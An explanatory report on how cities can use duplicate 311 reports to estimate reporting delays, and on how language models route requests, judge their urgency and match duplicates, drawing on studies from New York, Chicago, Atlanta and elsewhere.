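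Part of this pattern follows demographics. When the researchers added one trait at a time, a one-standard-deviation increase in population density was associated with about 8% faster reporting. The figure was about 6% for the white share of the population, 5% for income and 4% for college degrees. A larger Black share was associated with about 4% slower reporting. These effects are small compared with a threefold difference between places, so much of that difference probably has other sources. When the researchers combined the traits, the association with college degrees turned negative, and it faded once they also included density.

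In Chicago, more urgent problems were again reported faster, with open fire hydrants reported fastest, and reporting speed varied with density and the Black share of residents in the same direction as in New York. But areas with higher incomes or more graduates reported about 5% more slowly, and the white share made no difference. Areas with a larger Hispanic share reported about 6% faster. The researchers call the two cities' results largely consistent, a description that fits the findings on incident types better than those on income and education.

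A more familiar check for under-reporting, the number of reported incidents per street tree in each tract, would have missed the New York pattern. The researchers found that this ratio had a slightly negative relationship with the estimated reporting rate, so an auditor would have learned almost nothing from it about how readily people report.

### How far to trust the delays

The gap between Manhattan and Queens depends heavily on how the model treats incidents that never draw a second report. Because there are more of these than a plain Poisson process would produce, the researchers added a probability that an incident can draw only one report. For example, someone may want a tree pruned to make room for construction, which no passer-by would think to request. The fitted probability is 66%. The model then attributes all the duplicates to the remaining third of incidents, which raises the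 estimated reporting rate and shortens the estimated delays.

Without this addition, Manhattan's reporting rate is only 3% higher than that of Queens. The plain model implies an average delay of about 12 days for the hazardous tree in either borough, instead of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. The researchers prefer the version with the addition because it better matches the number of incidents with few or no duplicates, though the plain model does better for incidents with many. Neither version predicts the number of reports for a given incident very well, and they are about equally accurate. With the addition, Manhattan's reporting rate stays between 1.7 and 2.1 times that of Queens when the researchers change the 100-day limit to 30 or 200 days. A city that planned to use the delays would still need to know whether two-thirds of its incidents can draw only one report, and field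 staff could check that for a sample of trees.

Storms provide an independent test of predicted reporting delays because the time of the damage is known. Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York on August 4, 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day, compared with about 200 on an average day. The researchers assumed that all incidents reported over the next 10 days had started at noon on the 4th. They compared the actual delays with predictions from a model trained on earlier data. When they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88, and the predictions were only slightly too long. The correlation for individual incidents was 0.20 after Isaias and 0.13 after Tropical Storm Ida the following year.

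A low correlation for individual incidents is partly unavoidable. In a Poisson process, the standard deviation of the wait for the first report equals its average, so even someone who knew the reporting rate λ perfectly would predict the wait for a single tree poorly. The group result therefore supports using the estimates for averages, but a department shouldn't use them to decide when a particular branch fell.

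The storm test provides weaker support for the neighborhood differences. Incidents in the 30 groups differ in category and risk as well as location, so much of the model's 0.88 could come from predicting that people report hazards quickly. The test also leaves out anything reported after 10 days, so it can't check an estimate like 221 days for a root problem in Queens. People may also report differently after a storm, when the city is asking them to look for damage.

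Another check used the time between first and second reports from September 2020 to August 2022. The group averages again matched well, and the correlation for individual incidents was 0.21. This test covers ordinary days, but it includes only incidents that had a second report. It also assumes that people make the first report as quickly as the second.

### Whether more duplicates mean more danger

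Duplicates contain information about danger, since people report hazardous trees faster than trees that need pruning. But other factors raise the count just as much. In the main New York model, raising a tree's risk score from 5 to 12 slightly more than doubles the reporting rate, and moving the same tree from Queens to Manhattan also doubles it. Someone triaging by the number of reports alone can't tell whether risk or location explains a high count.

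The count also grows with time. For an incident that someone has already reported,

expected number of reports = 1 + λ × days since the first report

Slow service therefore produces duplicates. Incidents in Brooklyn had an average of 1.67 reports each and a median wait of 8.7 days for an inspection, compared with 1.12 reports and 2.3 days in Manhattan. In the main model, Manhattan's reporting rate is more than twice Brooklyn's, and even in the plain model it is slightly higher, although the number of reports per incident could suggest that Brooklyn's trees are more urgent or its residents more active.

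In Chicago, stop sign repair requests averaged 1.05 reports per incident, compared with 1.84 for street lights that were out. But the city completed half of the stop sign repairs within about three hours, while the median for street lights was almost 10 days, so a crew usually reached the stop sign before a second person could call. Once the model accounts for this difference in time, people report a damaged stop sign at about 2.7 times the rate of a dark street light. An agent that had learned urgency from report counts would put the street light first.

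The number of duplicates also depends on how visible a problem is. Sewer cave-ins in Chicago stayed open for a median of 58 days, which left plenty of time for duplicates, but they averaged only 1.05 reports each. In New York, inspectors told the researchers that root and sewer problems are hard for residents to find because they are often underground. A low count is a poor measure of how serious such a problem is.

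The most-reported incident in the Chicago data was a broken traffic light at a busy junction, with 162 reports. The count partly reflects the number of people at risk, which a city should care about, since a fault at a busy junction endangers more people than one on a quiet street. But 162 reports do not mean the fault was 162 times as dangerous as one that a single person reported. A department that wants to give weight to the number of people at risk can use traffic counts, which do not depend on who calls 311.

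In neighborhoods A and B, all incidents are equally serious and last 10 days. Suppose the city expedites any incident with three or more reports. On average, about eight of A's 100 incidents would reach that number, compared with about 24 of B's 73. B would have three times as many expedited repairs despite having fewer incidents. This concern applies in New York, where the parks department gives priority to incidents with more reports, as well as to more hazardous categories and earlier reports. The inspector general's audit found that repeated requests don't speed up the response in Chicago.

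### Who is behind the duplicates

The Poisson model assumes that one report does not make another more or less likely. A resident who keeps calling about the same branch violates that assumption. The parks department gave the researchers scrambled versions of callers' names, phone numbers and email addresses so that they could remove repeat calls about the same incident. This method could not identify repeat calls from people who left no details, so as a stricter test the researchers treated every such caller as a repeat of an earlier one. The estimates hardly changed. The researchers also found that successive reports about the same tree came at fairly even intervals, which is what a steady rate would produce and would be unlikely if there were frequent bursts of coordinated calls.

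That evidence covers street trees, which strangers come across independently. Liu and colleagues say that the method does not easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in an apartment or food poisoning, because the people affected are likely to talk to each other. Neighbors in a cold building may agree that one of them will call for everyone, or that everyone will call, so the same problem can produce one report or dozens. When a ceiling leaks in one apartment, only that household may know, so the city can learn nothing from a lack of duplicates. If an agent used duplicate counts to prioritize every type of request, problems inside homes would tend to fall behind problems on the street.

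Inspections affect the estimates too. New York's records link duplicates only for inspected incidents, so if a high number of reports helps to trigger an inspection, the data contain too many frequently reported trees. That would make residents look quicker to report problems than they are. The researchers expect little effect on comparisons between neighborhoods, because the department decides which incidents to inspect mainly by the type of problem, which the model already includes. This may not hold for a department that relies more on report counts.

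Some people file repeated complaints to cause trouble for a property owner. New York City Council member Joann Ariola introduced a bill in June 2026 to address this. According to the New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 924* (2026), the bill would require 311 to stop referring anonymous, non-emergency complaints about "harassed" properties to other agencies. A property would count as harassed after three anonymous complaints within six months that inspectors could not confirm or that concerned something legal, according to The Real Deal's *Council bill would shield “harassed” properties from 311 complaints* (2026). Ariola said people had told her of 10 to 15 Buildings Department visits that found nothing. Ann Korchak, who leads a group of small property owners, said many complaints can deter banks, insurers and buyers even when there are no violations.

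These accounts make it plausible that some high counts come from grudges, although neither Ariola nor Korchak gives a figure for how common this is. The bill is still in committee. *Int. No. 523* (Brannan and Yeger, 2024), a bill with the same title, spelled out how such a rule could work. The 311 center would record each further anonymous call but not pass it on, and the label would last for three months from the third complaint. A complaint would be anonymous if the caller did not give a name and address. A similar bill in the New York State Senate covers rental buildings. It would require agencies to investigate repeated anonymous complaints, but not after three unsubstantiated ones in six months.

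Under a rule like this, more complaints might suggest a more serious problem up to the third call, but after that they become a reason to ignore the next one. Three anonymous calls may come from one person with a grudge or from three tenants who fear their landlord, and the count is the same either way. An inspector may also fail to confirm a real problem that comes and goes. If the heat fails at night but is back on when the inspector arrives in the morning, the tenant's complaint is recorded as unsubstantiated.

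### Complaints written with AI

Chatbots could also change what a count of reports means, because they make complaints easier to write. Most of the evidence for a surge in complaints comes from bodies that review grievances about public services and companies. In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum collected monthly figures from a dozen such bodies in the UK and found a broad rise over three years, but described the evidence for AI's role as circumstantial and anecdotal. The article also cites an American study that found signs of AI-generated text in 18% of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

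The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* reports 27,625 complaints about English authorities in 2025–26, up 33% in a year. The ombudsman attributes the rise to a growing gap between what residents expect from councils and what they receive. By contrast, the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in the courtroom* cites an August 2026 BBC report that described AI-generated complaints as a growing burden on schools and local authorities. Both explanations could be right. Chatbots may help people complain about problems they had been putting up with, in which case the extra complaints would correct some earlier under-reporting.

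Similar wording is also a poor sign that one person sent several complaints. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) tells agencies that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words, and lists formal language and repeated phrases among the signs of AI-generated text. Two neighbors who ask the same chatbot to describe the same leaning tree may send nearly identical messages, but they are still separate witnesses. AI-generated text may also show less about how urgent a problem is. Barnet Council's *Using AI to help you with your complaint* warns residents that these tools can hide their vulnerabilities and what matters to them.

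For street problems, the closest example is Solve SF, an independent app for reporting to San Francisco's 311. According to the App Store's *Solve SF* page, the user takes a photo and presses submit, and AI helps describe and categorize the problem. A petition by its supporters, *Protect SF Civic Innovation*, says people used it to report more than 18,000 issues in less than four months. That figure doesn't show how many were duplicates, or how many people would have reported the problem anyway. In the model, an app like this raises λ wherever people use it. If it catches on in one district before others, duplicates there will increase even if the streets become no more dangerous.

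## Routing requests and judging urgency from their wording

Many 311 reports start as a few words from someone who doesn't know which department does what. "Sewage smell in the hallway" gives a problem and a place, but not who should fix it or how long it can wait. An agent built on a language model has to turn those five words into a category, a department and sometimes an urgency level. The category sets the deadline and determines which other reports the software compares this one with.

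### From free text to a category

The simplest method is to ask the model to label each request. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) includes a short written prompt for sorting customer-support tickets. The prompt contains the ticket's subject and text and a list of five priority levels from "critical" to "very low", and the model must reply with one level and nothing else. In a longer version, the model must first consider urgency, business impact, affected users and risk. A city could use the same kind of prompt with its own list of categories.

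Other systems compare a message with examples that people have already labeled. *KumbhDoot* (2026) describes a public-service assistant for mass gatherings that has about 520 example questions in English, Hindi and Marathi, each labeled with one of 26 purposes. A program called an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a new message q, the assistant calculates

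similarity to example i = φ(q) · eᵢ

where φ(q) is the list for the message, eᵢ is the list for the example, and the dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the products. The message takes the label of the most similar example. Before this step, the software looks for emergency phrases, and a match sends the message to a set of fixed rules instead. The weak point is the examples. If none of them resembles the way some residents describe a problem, the closest one may belong to the wrong category.

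Software can still sort messages better than busy staff do. In *AI Appeals Processor*, Beskorovainyi (2026) used 10,000 Russian-language appeals to government, each belonging to one of three types. BERT, a language model much smaller than those behind today's chatbots, classified 82% of the test appeals correctly, compared with 67% for individual operators. Average handling time fell from 22.5 minutes to 10.25. A better model would not fix most of the remaining errors, because they occurred where the legal definitions of a complaint and an application overlap and many appeals contain both.

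### One smell, three categories

Suppose a city's list has three categories that could fit the sewage smell. The deadlines and search areas here are invented for the example.

| Category | Department | Deadline | Where the software looks for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewer odor | Water and sewers | 7 days | Same block, past two weeks |
| Plumbing defect in a building | Housing inspection | 21 days | Same building, past month |
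| Possible gas leak | Fire | Immediate | Same building, past few hours |

If the agent sends a request about a sewage smell to a sewer crew, the crew may open a manhole, find the sewer clear and close the request while a waste pipe inside the building keeps leaking. If it sends the request to a housing inspector, the inspector comes within three weeks, which is too late if the street sewer is backing up into several basements. If it sends the request to a fire crew, the crew comes at once. The trip is wasted if the smell comes from a dried-out drain, but there could be a gas leak, because suppliers add a sulfurous smell to natural gas that a resident could mistake for sewage.

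Suppose a neighbor in the same building reports "dirty water coming up through the basement drain". The agent filed the first report as a plumbing defect, and it reasonably files this one under sewer odor. The software never compares the two reports, so the city has two minor problems on record instead of one serious one.

If software picks the right one of three categories 82% of the time and splits its errors evenly between the other two, two reports about one incident will land in the same category about 69% of the time. At the operators' 67% accuracy, the figure is about 50%. These rough estimates assume that errors are independent, which they would not be if both neighbors used the same misleading word. Still, more accurate routing could keep more duplicates together than staff do now.

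Liu and colleagues estimate reporting speed from duplicates, so scattered duplicates also distort their estimates. A misrouted second report looks like the only report of a new incident. If residents of one neighborhood describe problems in more varied ways, or in several languages, more of their duplicates may be misrouted, and they will seem slower to report problems than they are.

The best account of these failures in a working 311 system is *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 16 people and 144 survey comments about Atlanta's chatbot. The chatbot matches keywords and does not use a large language model. One user had to report a sidewalk problem as a street problem before the chatbot would open a case. Others failed when giving their address. When the chatbot asked which city they were in, every person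 interviewed typed "Atlanta", although the metropolitan area contains 140 municipalities and many people who say they live in Atlanta live in a different one.

A large language model would probably handle unexpected words better, but it would still need a suitable category and correct information about who is responsible for what. The people interviewed were unusually involved in civic life, and 11 of the 16 had used 311 more than five times, so residents who know the system less well may have more trouble.

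### Language models as prioritizers

An expert can usually say which department should have handled a report, but it is harder to check a judgment about which of two people needs help more. A city that asks a model to make that judgment also leaves it to choose the principle for deciding who comes first. The most relevant tests come from homeless services in St. Louis, where intensive housing programs have too few places and caseworkers use questionnaire scores to help decide who gets one.

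In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) first gave models ten pairs of household profiles. For each pair, a model had to choose which household would get longer-term transitional housing and which would get an emergency shelter. They asked GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, two versions of Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model about each pair ten times. Given only the household data, a model mostly gave the same answer each time it saw a pair, but across pairs it switched between favoring the household more likely to become homeless again and favoring the one less likely to. People without special training had done much the same in an earlier experiment.

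When the researchers gave the models only predictions of who would become homeless again, GPT-3.5 consistently favored the households at higher risk, and all the other models consistently favored those at lower risk. Two cities that bought different models could therefore adopt opposite policies without anyone having debated either.

The researchers then had two small models, Llama-3-8B and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), rank real households from their questionnaire answers. The model compared about 40% of all possible pairs, and a standard method combined its choices into a ranking. The researchers ran the whole process twice. In Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, the same team repeated the exercise with Llama-3-8B, a newer DeepSeek model and Qwen2.5-7B. The agreement between two runs was as follows, where 1 means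 identical rankings and 0 means no relationship:

| Group | Households | DeepSeek 7B, 2025 | Llama-3-8B, 2025 | Llama-3-8B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Families | 698 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The 2025 figures are Spearman correlations and the 2026 figures are Kendall's τ, which is usually lower for the same data, so the improvement is real. The model and the households were the same, but the prompt changed. The later prompt, which the researchers had revised repeatedly to get consistent answers, defined vulnerability as the likelihood of needing homeless services again within two years and asked for a short justification. A city could easily have used something closer to the first prompt and never noticed the problem, because a single run produces a tidy list with either prompt.

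In the 2026 tests, τ ranged from about 0.85 to 0.93 across all three models and a fourth dataset of emergency-room patients. At a τ of 0.85, two runs put 7.5% of pairs in opposite orders.

Models can also contradict themselves within one run, by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. The researchers count these circles with

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

where T is the number of circular triples and T_max is the largest number possible. With hundreds of households, ζ is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triples that are circular. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.93, so roughly 2% to 5% of triples were circular, compared with 25% for coin flips. Llama had the fewest circles in every dataset, while Qwen gave the most stable rankings between runs.

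These contradictions would matter little if they involved only households with nearly equal needs. The researchers argue that they also involve households whose needs differ more, because the share of circular triples stayed about the same as the number of households grew. But the researchers varied that number by drawing random subsets of the same households, and a random subset has the same share of circular triples on average as the full set, whatever causes them. The test therefore can't show whether the contradictions extend beyond households with nearly equal needs.

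A model can also be consistently wrong, putting the wrong household first every time. In the 2025 tests, the models' rankings correlated only weakly with the two official scores used in St. Louis, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. For single adults, the main official score predicted who received intensive housing with an accuracy of 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama reached 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, neither the scores nor the models did much better than guessing. Other researchers have criticized the main score as biased, so a ranking that differs from it is not necessarily wrong. The 2026 study left out the comparison with experts.

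Neither study tested the leading models of 2026. For the ranking, the researchers used only small models that could run on their own computers, because the questionnaire answers were confidential. The results may not hold for stronger models, though a city with similar privacy rules might well choose a small one.

### When the wording changes and the facts do not

Some systems deliberately give angry messages higher priority. A ticket-priority policy in *TypedBench* (2026), a set of tests for decision models, gives 0 points for a question, 1 for a routine request and 2 if the customer can't use the service or money is at stake. It adds a point for anger and another for a premium account. An angry premium customer with a routine request scores 3, ahead of a calm ordinary customer who is locked out and scores 2. The scoring instructions in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026),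 a field experiment at Alibaba, rate the urgency of a plain message about a failed payment as 1, and that of a demand to fix a payment immediately, with a threat to complain, as 3. A shop may have good reason to calm angry customers first, but a city that copied these rules would move polite residents down the list.

Tone can also affect a model that has no such rule. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested this with complaints about financial companies from a US federal database. Two models were told to keep every fact while rewriting each of 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, which were meant to suggest writers of different ages, education, social status and places. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a decision model called Jev then decided whether the writer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

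Group differences were small. The largest was for GPT-4o-mini, which awarded money 0.47 percentage points more often to complaints in a college-educated style than to those in a high-school style, so complaints in the high-school style received about 5% fewer awards. Changes to the facts affected all three systems at least 49 times as much as changes to style did.

Individual decisions were less stable. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini and about 3% with Jev. For 23% of complaints, GPT-5-mini did not make the same decision on all 36 versions. These figures are larger than they look because awards were rare. A lottery that awarded money as often as GPT-5-mini did would give two versions different decisions only about 20% of the time. Two other models checked a sample and judged that some rewrites had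 changed a fact, but excluding those rewrites made little difference.

Priest also tried rewriting every complaint into one plain, polite style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education and social-status gaps by about 90%. With Jev, it reversed the age and education gaps, so that complaints originally written in younger and less educated styles did slightly better. The rewriting did not make individual decisions noticeably more stable with either model. A city that standardized its reports this way would need to test the result with its own model.

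Tone has larger effects in medical triage. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on whether patients could look after themselves, needed a visit or needed tests. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did. On versions rewritten to be more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

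Some rewrites may have changed the medical content, so the researchers also looked at only the cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen's by 13, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians, and often did so even more after rewording. In a city with a fixed number of crews, marking too many reports urgent makes the truly urgent ones wait longer.

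*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) likewise found that models were more sensitive than clinicians to gender and style. It also found that summaries written by a language model changed the clinicians' decisions but not the models'. In cities where an agent takes the report and an employee confirms the department or the priority, an employee who reads only the agent's summary may therefore judge the problem differently from one who reads the resident's own words.

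No published test of this kind appears to exist for 311 reports. The experiments on bank complaints and patients do not isolate the effect of length or compare phone transcripts with messages typed in an app. A detailed written report could plausibly get a higher urgency rating than "sewage smell in the hallway", but the size of that effect in a city system is unknown.

### Language and script

*LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) translated 100 short emergency scenarios from English into 29 languages and asked a model to rate their urgency. The model rated a major gas leak in a residential area as critical in English, high in Spanish, medium in Chinese, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic. People who rated the scenarios in English and in Spanish, Greek, Bengali or Hindi mostly agreed.

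This result is alarming, but it comes from a weak model. The test used the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which officially supports only eight languages, and in more than half of the 30 languages it failed to give a usable rating for at least 80% of the scenarios. Machine translation may also have removed some of the urgency from the texts. The test is a good reason not to use very small models for multilingual triage, but it is weak evidence about larger ones.

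*Script Gap* (2025) found a more moderate effect in messages about maternal and newborn health in India. Models judged messages in six Indian languages about as accurately as English ones when the writer used the language's own script, with average scores of 74.8 and 74.7 out of 100. When the same messages used the Latin alphabet, as many people do on their phones, the average fell to 70.9. Kannada fell from 79.1 to 67.9, while Punjabi hardly changed. These figures include only messages that the model seemed to have understood in both scripts, so failure to read the text does not explain the gap.

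The same research shows why a city should measure emergency recognition separately from the overall score. On a sample of 500 messages, GPT-4o's overall score ranged only from 0.756 to 0.767 across four prompts, but the share of real emergencies it recognized ranged from 48% to 61%.

### Whether agents could reach people who report little

One argument for using agents is that the present system already misses people. In New York's heat complaints, limited English was one of the few fairly consistent signs of under-reporting. An agent that understands Bengali could take a report from a Bengali-speaking household at two in the morning that would otherwise never be made. Even with a somewhat inaccurate urgency level, that report may be better for the household than none.

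Machine translation also works better into English, the direction a city needs for taking reports, than out of it. In tests by Ticona and Anastasopoulos on text about Covid-19, a dedicated translation system averaged 41 points into English and 32 into other languages. They consider scores above 35 generally understandable. An agent might therefore translate a report well enough to file it but send back confusing instructions.

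Follow-up questions could also help. For the sewage smell, an agent could ask whether there is standing water, whether it smells like rotten eggs and whether other floors have the smell. The answers would separate the three categories much better than the original five words, and would give the model facts to judge by instead of tone. But people may give up at any question. One user of Atlanta's chatbot complained of having to play "50 questions" to get garbage collected, and that chatbot made people start again after a mistake.

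Some of these services exist without AI. When Tang called New York's 311 about an identity card, the service quickly brought in a Mandarin interpreter. The call ran into difficulty because a category was missing, not because of language.

There is little evidence that agents lead new people to file reports. In Atlanta, cases filed through the chatbot rose from 836 to 1,069 a month between 2023 and 2024, and its share of all requests rose from 1.79% to 2.58%. Zhou and colleagues do not report where those users live or whether they would otherwise have phoned. They cite Pak and colleagues, who found that digital participation platforms tend to marginalize low-income and ethnically diverse communities. One Atlanta resident said she gets texts from neighbors who use technology less, asking her to file reports for them. A chatbot might save her time, but the neighbors would still depend on her.

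## Matching duplicate reports, and the errors of matching

Once a report has a category, software can compare it with earlier reports to check whether the city already knows about the incident. The simplest rule treats two reports as duplicates if they have the same type and address and arrived within a set time of each other. Chicago's automatic matching relies on rules like this. They take little computing power, and staff can easily see why two reports were matched. But they need an exact address, so they are of little use for a pothole in the middle of an intersection or a broken bench in a park.

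### Searching by distance

Many systems therefore search within a radius. Infor's *Duplicate request search*, part of the manual for a municipal software package, describes settings for whether the request types must match, how far from the new report to look, and how many minutes to look back. A city can choose different values for each type of request, which is useful because one flooded street may produce reports from several hundred meters apart, while two separate broken street lights may stand 30 meters apart. Entering 0 for the minutes removes the time limit, so a search about a new pothole could return a request from years ago.

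On FixMyStreet Pro, a reporting service for British councils, the resident decides whether a problem has already been reported. mySociety's *Stop right there! That’s already been reported* (2019) describes a trial in Bath and North East Somerset. The service looked for open reports of the same category within a small radius and showed their text and photos to the resident, who could then subscribe to an existing report or file a new one. For a time the radius was 250 meters for every council, according to SocietyWorks' *The duplicate report suggestion radius on FixMyStreet Pro is now customisable* (2023). Councils asked to set their own and now can. SocietyWorks suggests a smaller radius for areas with many similar but separate problems.

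Asking residents has an advantage because they have seen the problem, while the software has only a description of it. They can still choose the wrong report if they are in a hurry. *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (2022) describes a similar approach at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its bug tracker suggests existing reports while a user is typing a new one. This saves work, but when users don't file duplicates, there are no timestamps from them for estimating the reporting rate, unless the system records when each person subscribed to the existing report.

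Glen Eira, a council in Melbourne, once received 34 reports about one broken water fountain within a few hours, and staff had to answer each one. Since June 2025, the council has used a system that compares the photos, locations, categories, times and descriptions of reports, then asks the resident to confirm a match, according to *How City of Glen Eira expects to save 88k per year*, a page by the vendor, Snap Send Solve.

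### Comparing descriptions with embeddings

Distance and category can't separate a pothole from a sunken manhole cover beside it if residents file both as street defects. To compare the descriptions, software can use embeddings, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces from texts. It usually measures how similar two embeddings v and w are by the angle between them:

similarity = (v · w) / (‖v‖ × ‖w‖)

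The dot means the same as in KumbhDoot's formula, and ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the similarity depend only on the vectors' directions. With two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have far more numbers, but the calculation is the same. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, the software treats the reports as duplicates.

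Matching reports by counting shared words would be simpler but can fail badly, as *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper studies stack traces, which list the functions a program was running when it crashed. Two crash reports from Eclipse, a tool for programmers, shared 27 consecutive lines of routine code but concerned different bugs. Two reports from a similar tool, NetBeans, had only four lines in common but concerned the same bug. The paper's encoder, trained on pairs of duplicates and non-duplicates, gave the NetBeans pair a similarity of 0.889, compared with 0.309 for an unrelated crash.

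Two complaints can share a street name and a polite opening even when one is about a tree and the other about a hydrant. An encoder that wasn't trained on a city's complaints may give too much weight to the shared parts, so the city would need to test it on pairs of complaints that staff have already checked.

### TickIt, from summary to merged issue

*TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of this method in daily use. The system handles support tickets for Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud computing platform. A customer opens a ticket and chats with a support analyst. After each exchange, a language model decides whether to escalate the ticket by alerting an engineer or a manager. Between August and December 2024, the system processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012.

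One fault can affect many customers, so TickIt checks for duplicates before it sends an alert. A language model first summarizes the issue and names the product, leaving out greetings and other details that would affect the embedding. The product name matters because "Multiple instances have encountered errors" may describe an emergency on expensive servers or a routine retry in a data-processing job. A city's version would need to name the object, since "wire down" could mean a telephone cable or a power line.

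TickIt then turns the summary into an embedding and compares it with the embedding of every open ticket that it has already escalated. If the similarity to the closest match is above the threshold, TickIt links the new ticket to that match. Otherwise, it escalates the new ticket separately. (The paper reverses these two outcomes when it describes the rule, but its discussion of the results makes the intention clear.) When a customer closes a ticket, TickIt stops comparing new tickets with it, so a fault that returns a month later counts as a new issue.

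After linking a ticket, TickIt uses the language model to write a new description of what all the linked tickets have in common. It then compares later tickets with that description instead of one customer's account. The evaluation measured precision, which falls when the system groups tickets wrongly, recall, which falls when it fails to put tickets where they belong, and F1, which combines the two. Rewriting the descriptions raised F1 from 0.864 to 0.879 overall, and from 0.706 to 0.749 for issues with more than one linked ticket.

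Rewriting could also make one mistake lead to others. If software wrongly linked a hanging limb to a leaning tree and rewrote the issue as "dangerous street tree", that description would resemble many later reports about other trees. The ByteDance researchers plotted four groups of tickets and found that the rewritten descriptions stayed close to the originals. This is reassuring, but four groups is a very small sample.

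They tried thresholds from 0.86 to 0.95 and put 0.88 into use because it had the highest F1. A selection of their results follows.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.945 | 0.806 | 0.865 |
| 0.88 | 0.932 | 0.847 | 0.879 |
| 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.845 | 0.870 |
| 0.95 | 0.910 | 0.829 | 0.849 |

TickIt's precision falls as its matching threshold rises, although a stricter threshold should produce fewer false merges. This is probably because the researchers scored how well TickIt sorted tickets into groups, not whether each pair was a true match. A missed duplicate that starts its own group can therefore lower precision. Only 14.7% of the labeled tickets were duplicates, so a system that never linked any tickets would have correctly kept about 85% of them separate. A city can't use these scores to predict how many false merges it would get.

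Liu and colleagues at ByteDance also warn that their method may wrongly merge tickets with the same symptoms but different root causes. For example, two neighbors might each report that the street light outside is out, when one light has a dead lamp and the other has a cut cable. A better encoder would not help, because the two messages mean the same thing.

The opposite problem occurs when one incident has several symptoms. *A Roadmap towards Intelligent Operations for Reliable Cloud Computing Systems* (2023) proposes linking tickets through the alerts that the cloud system produces. If two customers describe different failures but both tickets connect to alerts from the same incident, the software groups them. Similarly, if a water main bursts and one resident reports a dry tap while another reports a flooded street, a water department could use a pressure alarm to connect the two reports.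 The method would help little with trees and sidewalks, which rarely have sensors.

### Asking a language model about each pair

A language model can also read two reports together and judge whether they concern the same incident. But New York completes about 10,300 service requests a day, and comparing every pair from a single day would take about 53 million judgments. The software therefore needs a less computationally intensive way to discard most pairs before the model reads any.

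*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used this combination to check whether software bugs that AI agents found matched bugs that programmers later fixed. A filter calculated six kinds of similarity, including overlap in wording and in the lines of code involved, and kept a pair if any one was high enough. In a test, it kept 2.7% of 17,177 pairs, including all 67 that experts had confirmed as matches. The language model Gemini 3.5 Flash then judged whether fixing the underlying cause of either bug would also fix the other.

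Over five runs, an average of 98.8% of the pairs the model accepted were true matches, and it found an average of 97.6% of the 67 true matches. Each run missed one or two true matches and wrongly accepted at most one pair. The whole process costs about $5 to $8 per 1,000 findings. The researchers applied a stricter standard when they used the same method to merge duplicates in their own list of bugs.

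A city could change the question slightly and ask the model whether the second report would still need a visit after a crew had dealt with the first. This is better than asking whether the reports are similar, because it concerns the repair. But the software bugs came with detailed descriptions and exact lines of code, whereas a resident may write only "light out near the school". The model would probably do worse on such reports, and sometimes the right answer would be that nobody can tell without visiting the site.

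### A wasted trip or a missed incident

A missed duplicate usually wastes staff time or sends a crew to a problem that another crew has already fixed. A false merge can leave an incident with no response, as when software mistakes a report of a hanging limb for a duplicate report of a leaning tree.

How sure a city should be before it merges depends on these costs. Let p be the probability that two reports concern the same incident, W the cost of a wasted trip and H the harm from missing an incident. Merging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H, and keeping the reports separate has an expected cost of p × W. Merging is therefore worthwhile only if

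p > H / (H + W)

If missing an incident is nine times as bad as a wasted trip, the city should merge two reports only when it is more than 90% sure they describe the same incident. If missing one is 99 times as bad, as might be reasonable for a possible gas leak, the city needs to be more than 99% sure. A much lower threshold would be justified for a faded road sign.

To convert a similarity score into a probability, staff would have to check a sample of pairs at each level of similarity and record how many were real duplicates, because a score of 0.88 does not mean an 88% chance that two reports match. Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 does not solve this either, because F1 gives precision and recall equal weight regardless of how much harm each kind of mistake does. That may be acceptable at Volcano Engine, where customers are usually still chatting with a support analyst when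 TickIt links their ticket wrongly, but a resident whose report a city has wrongly merged may have nobody to talk to.

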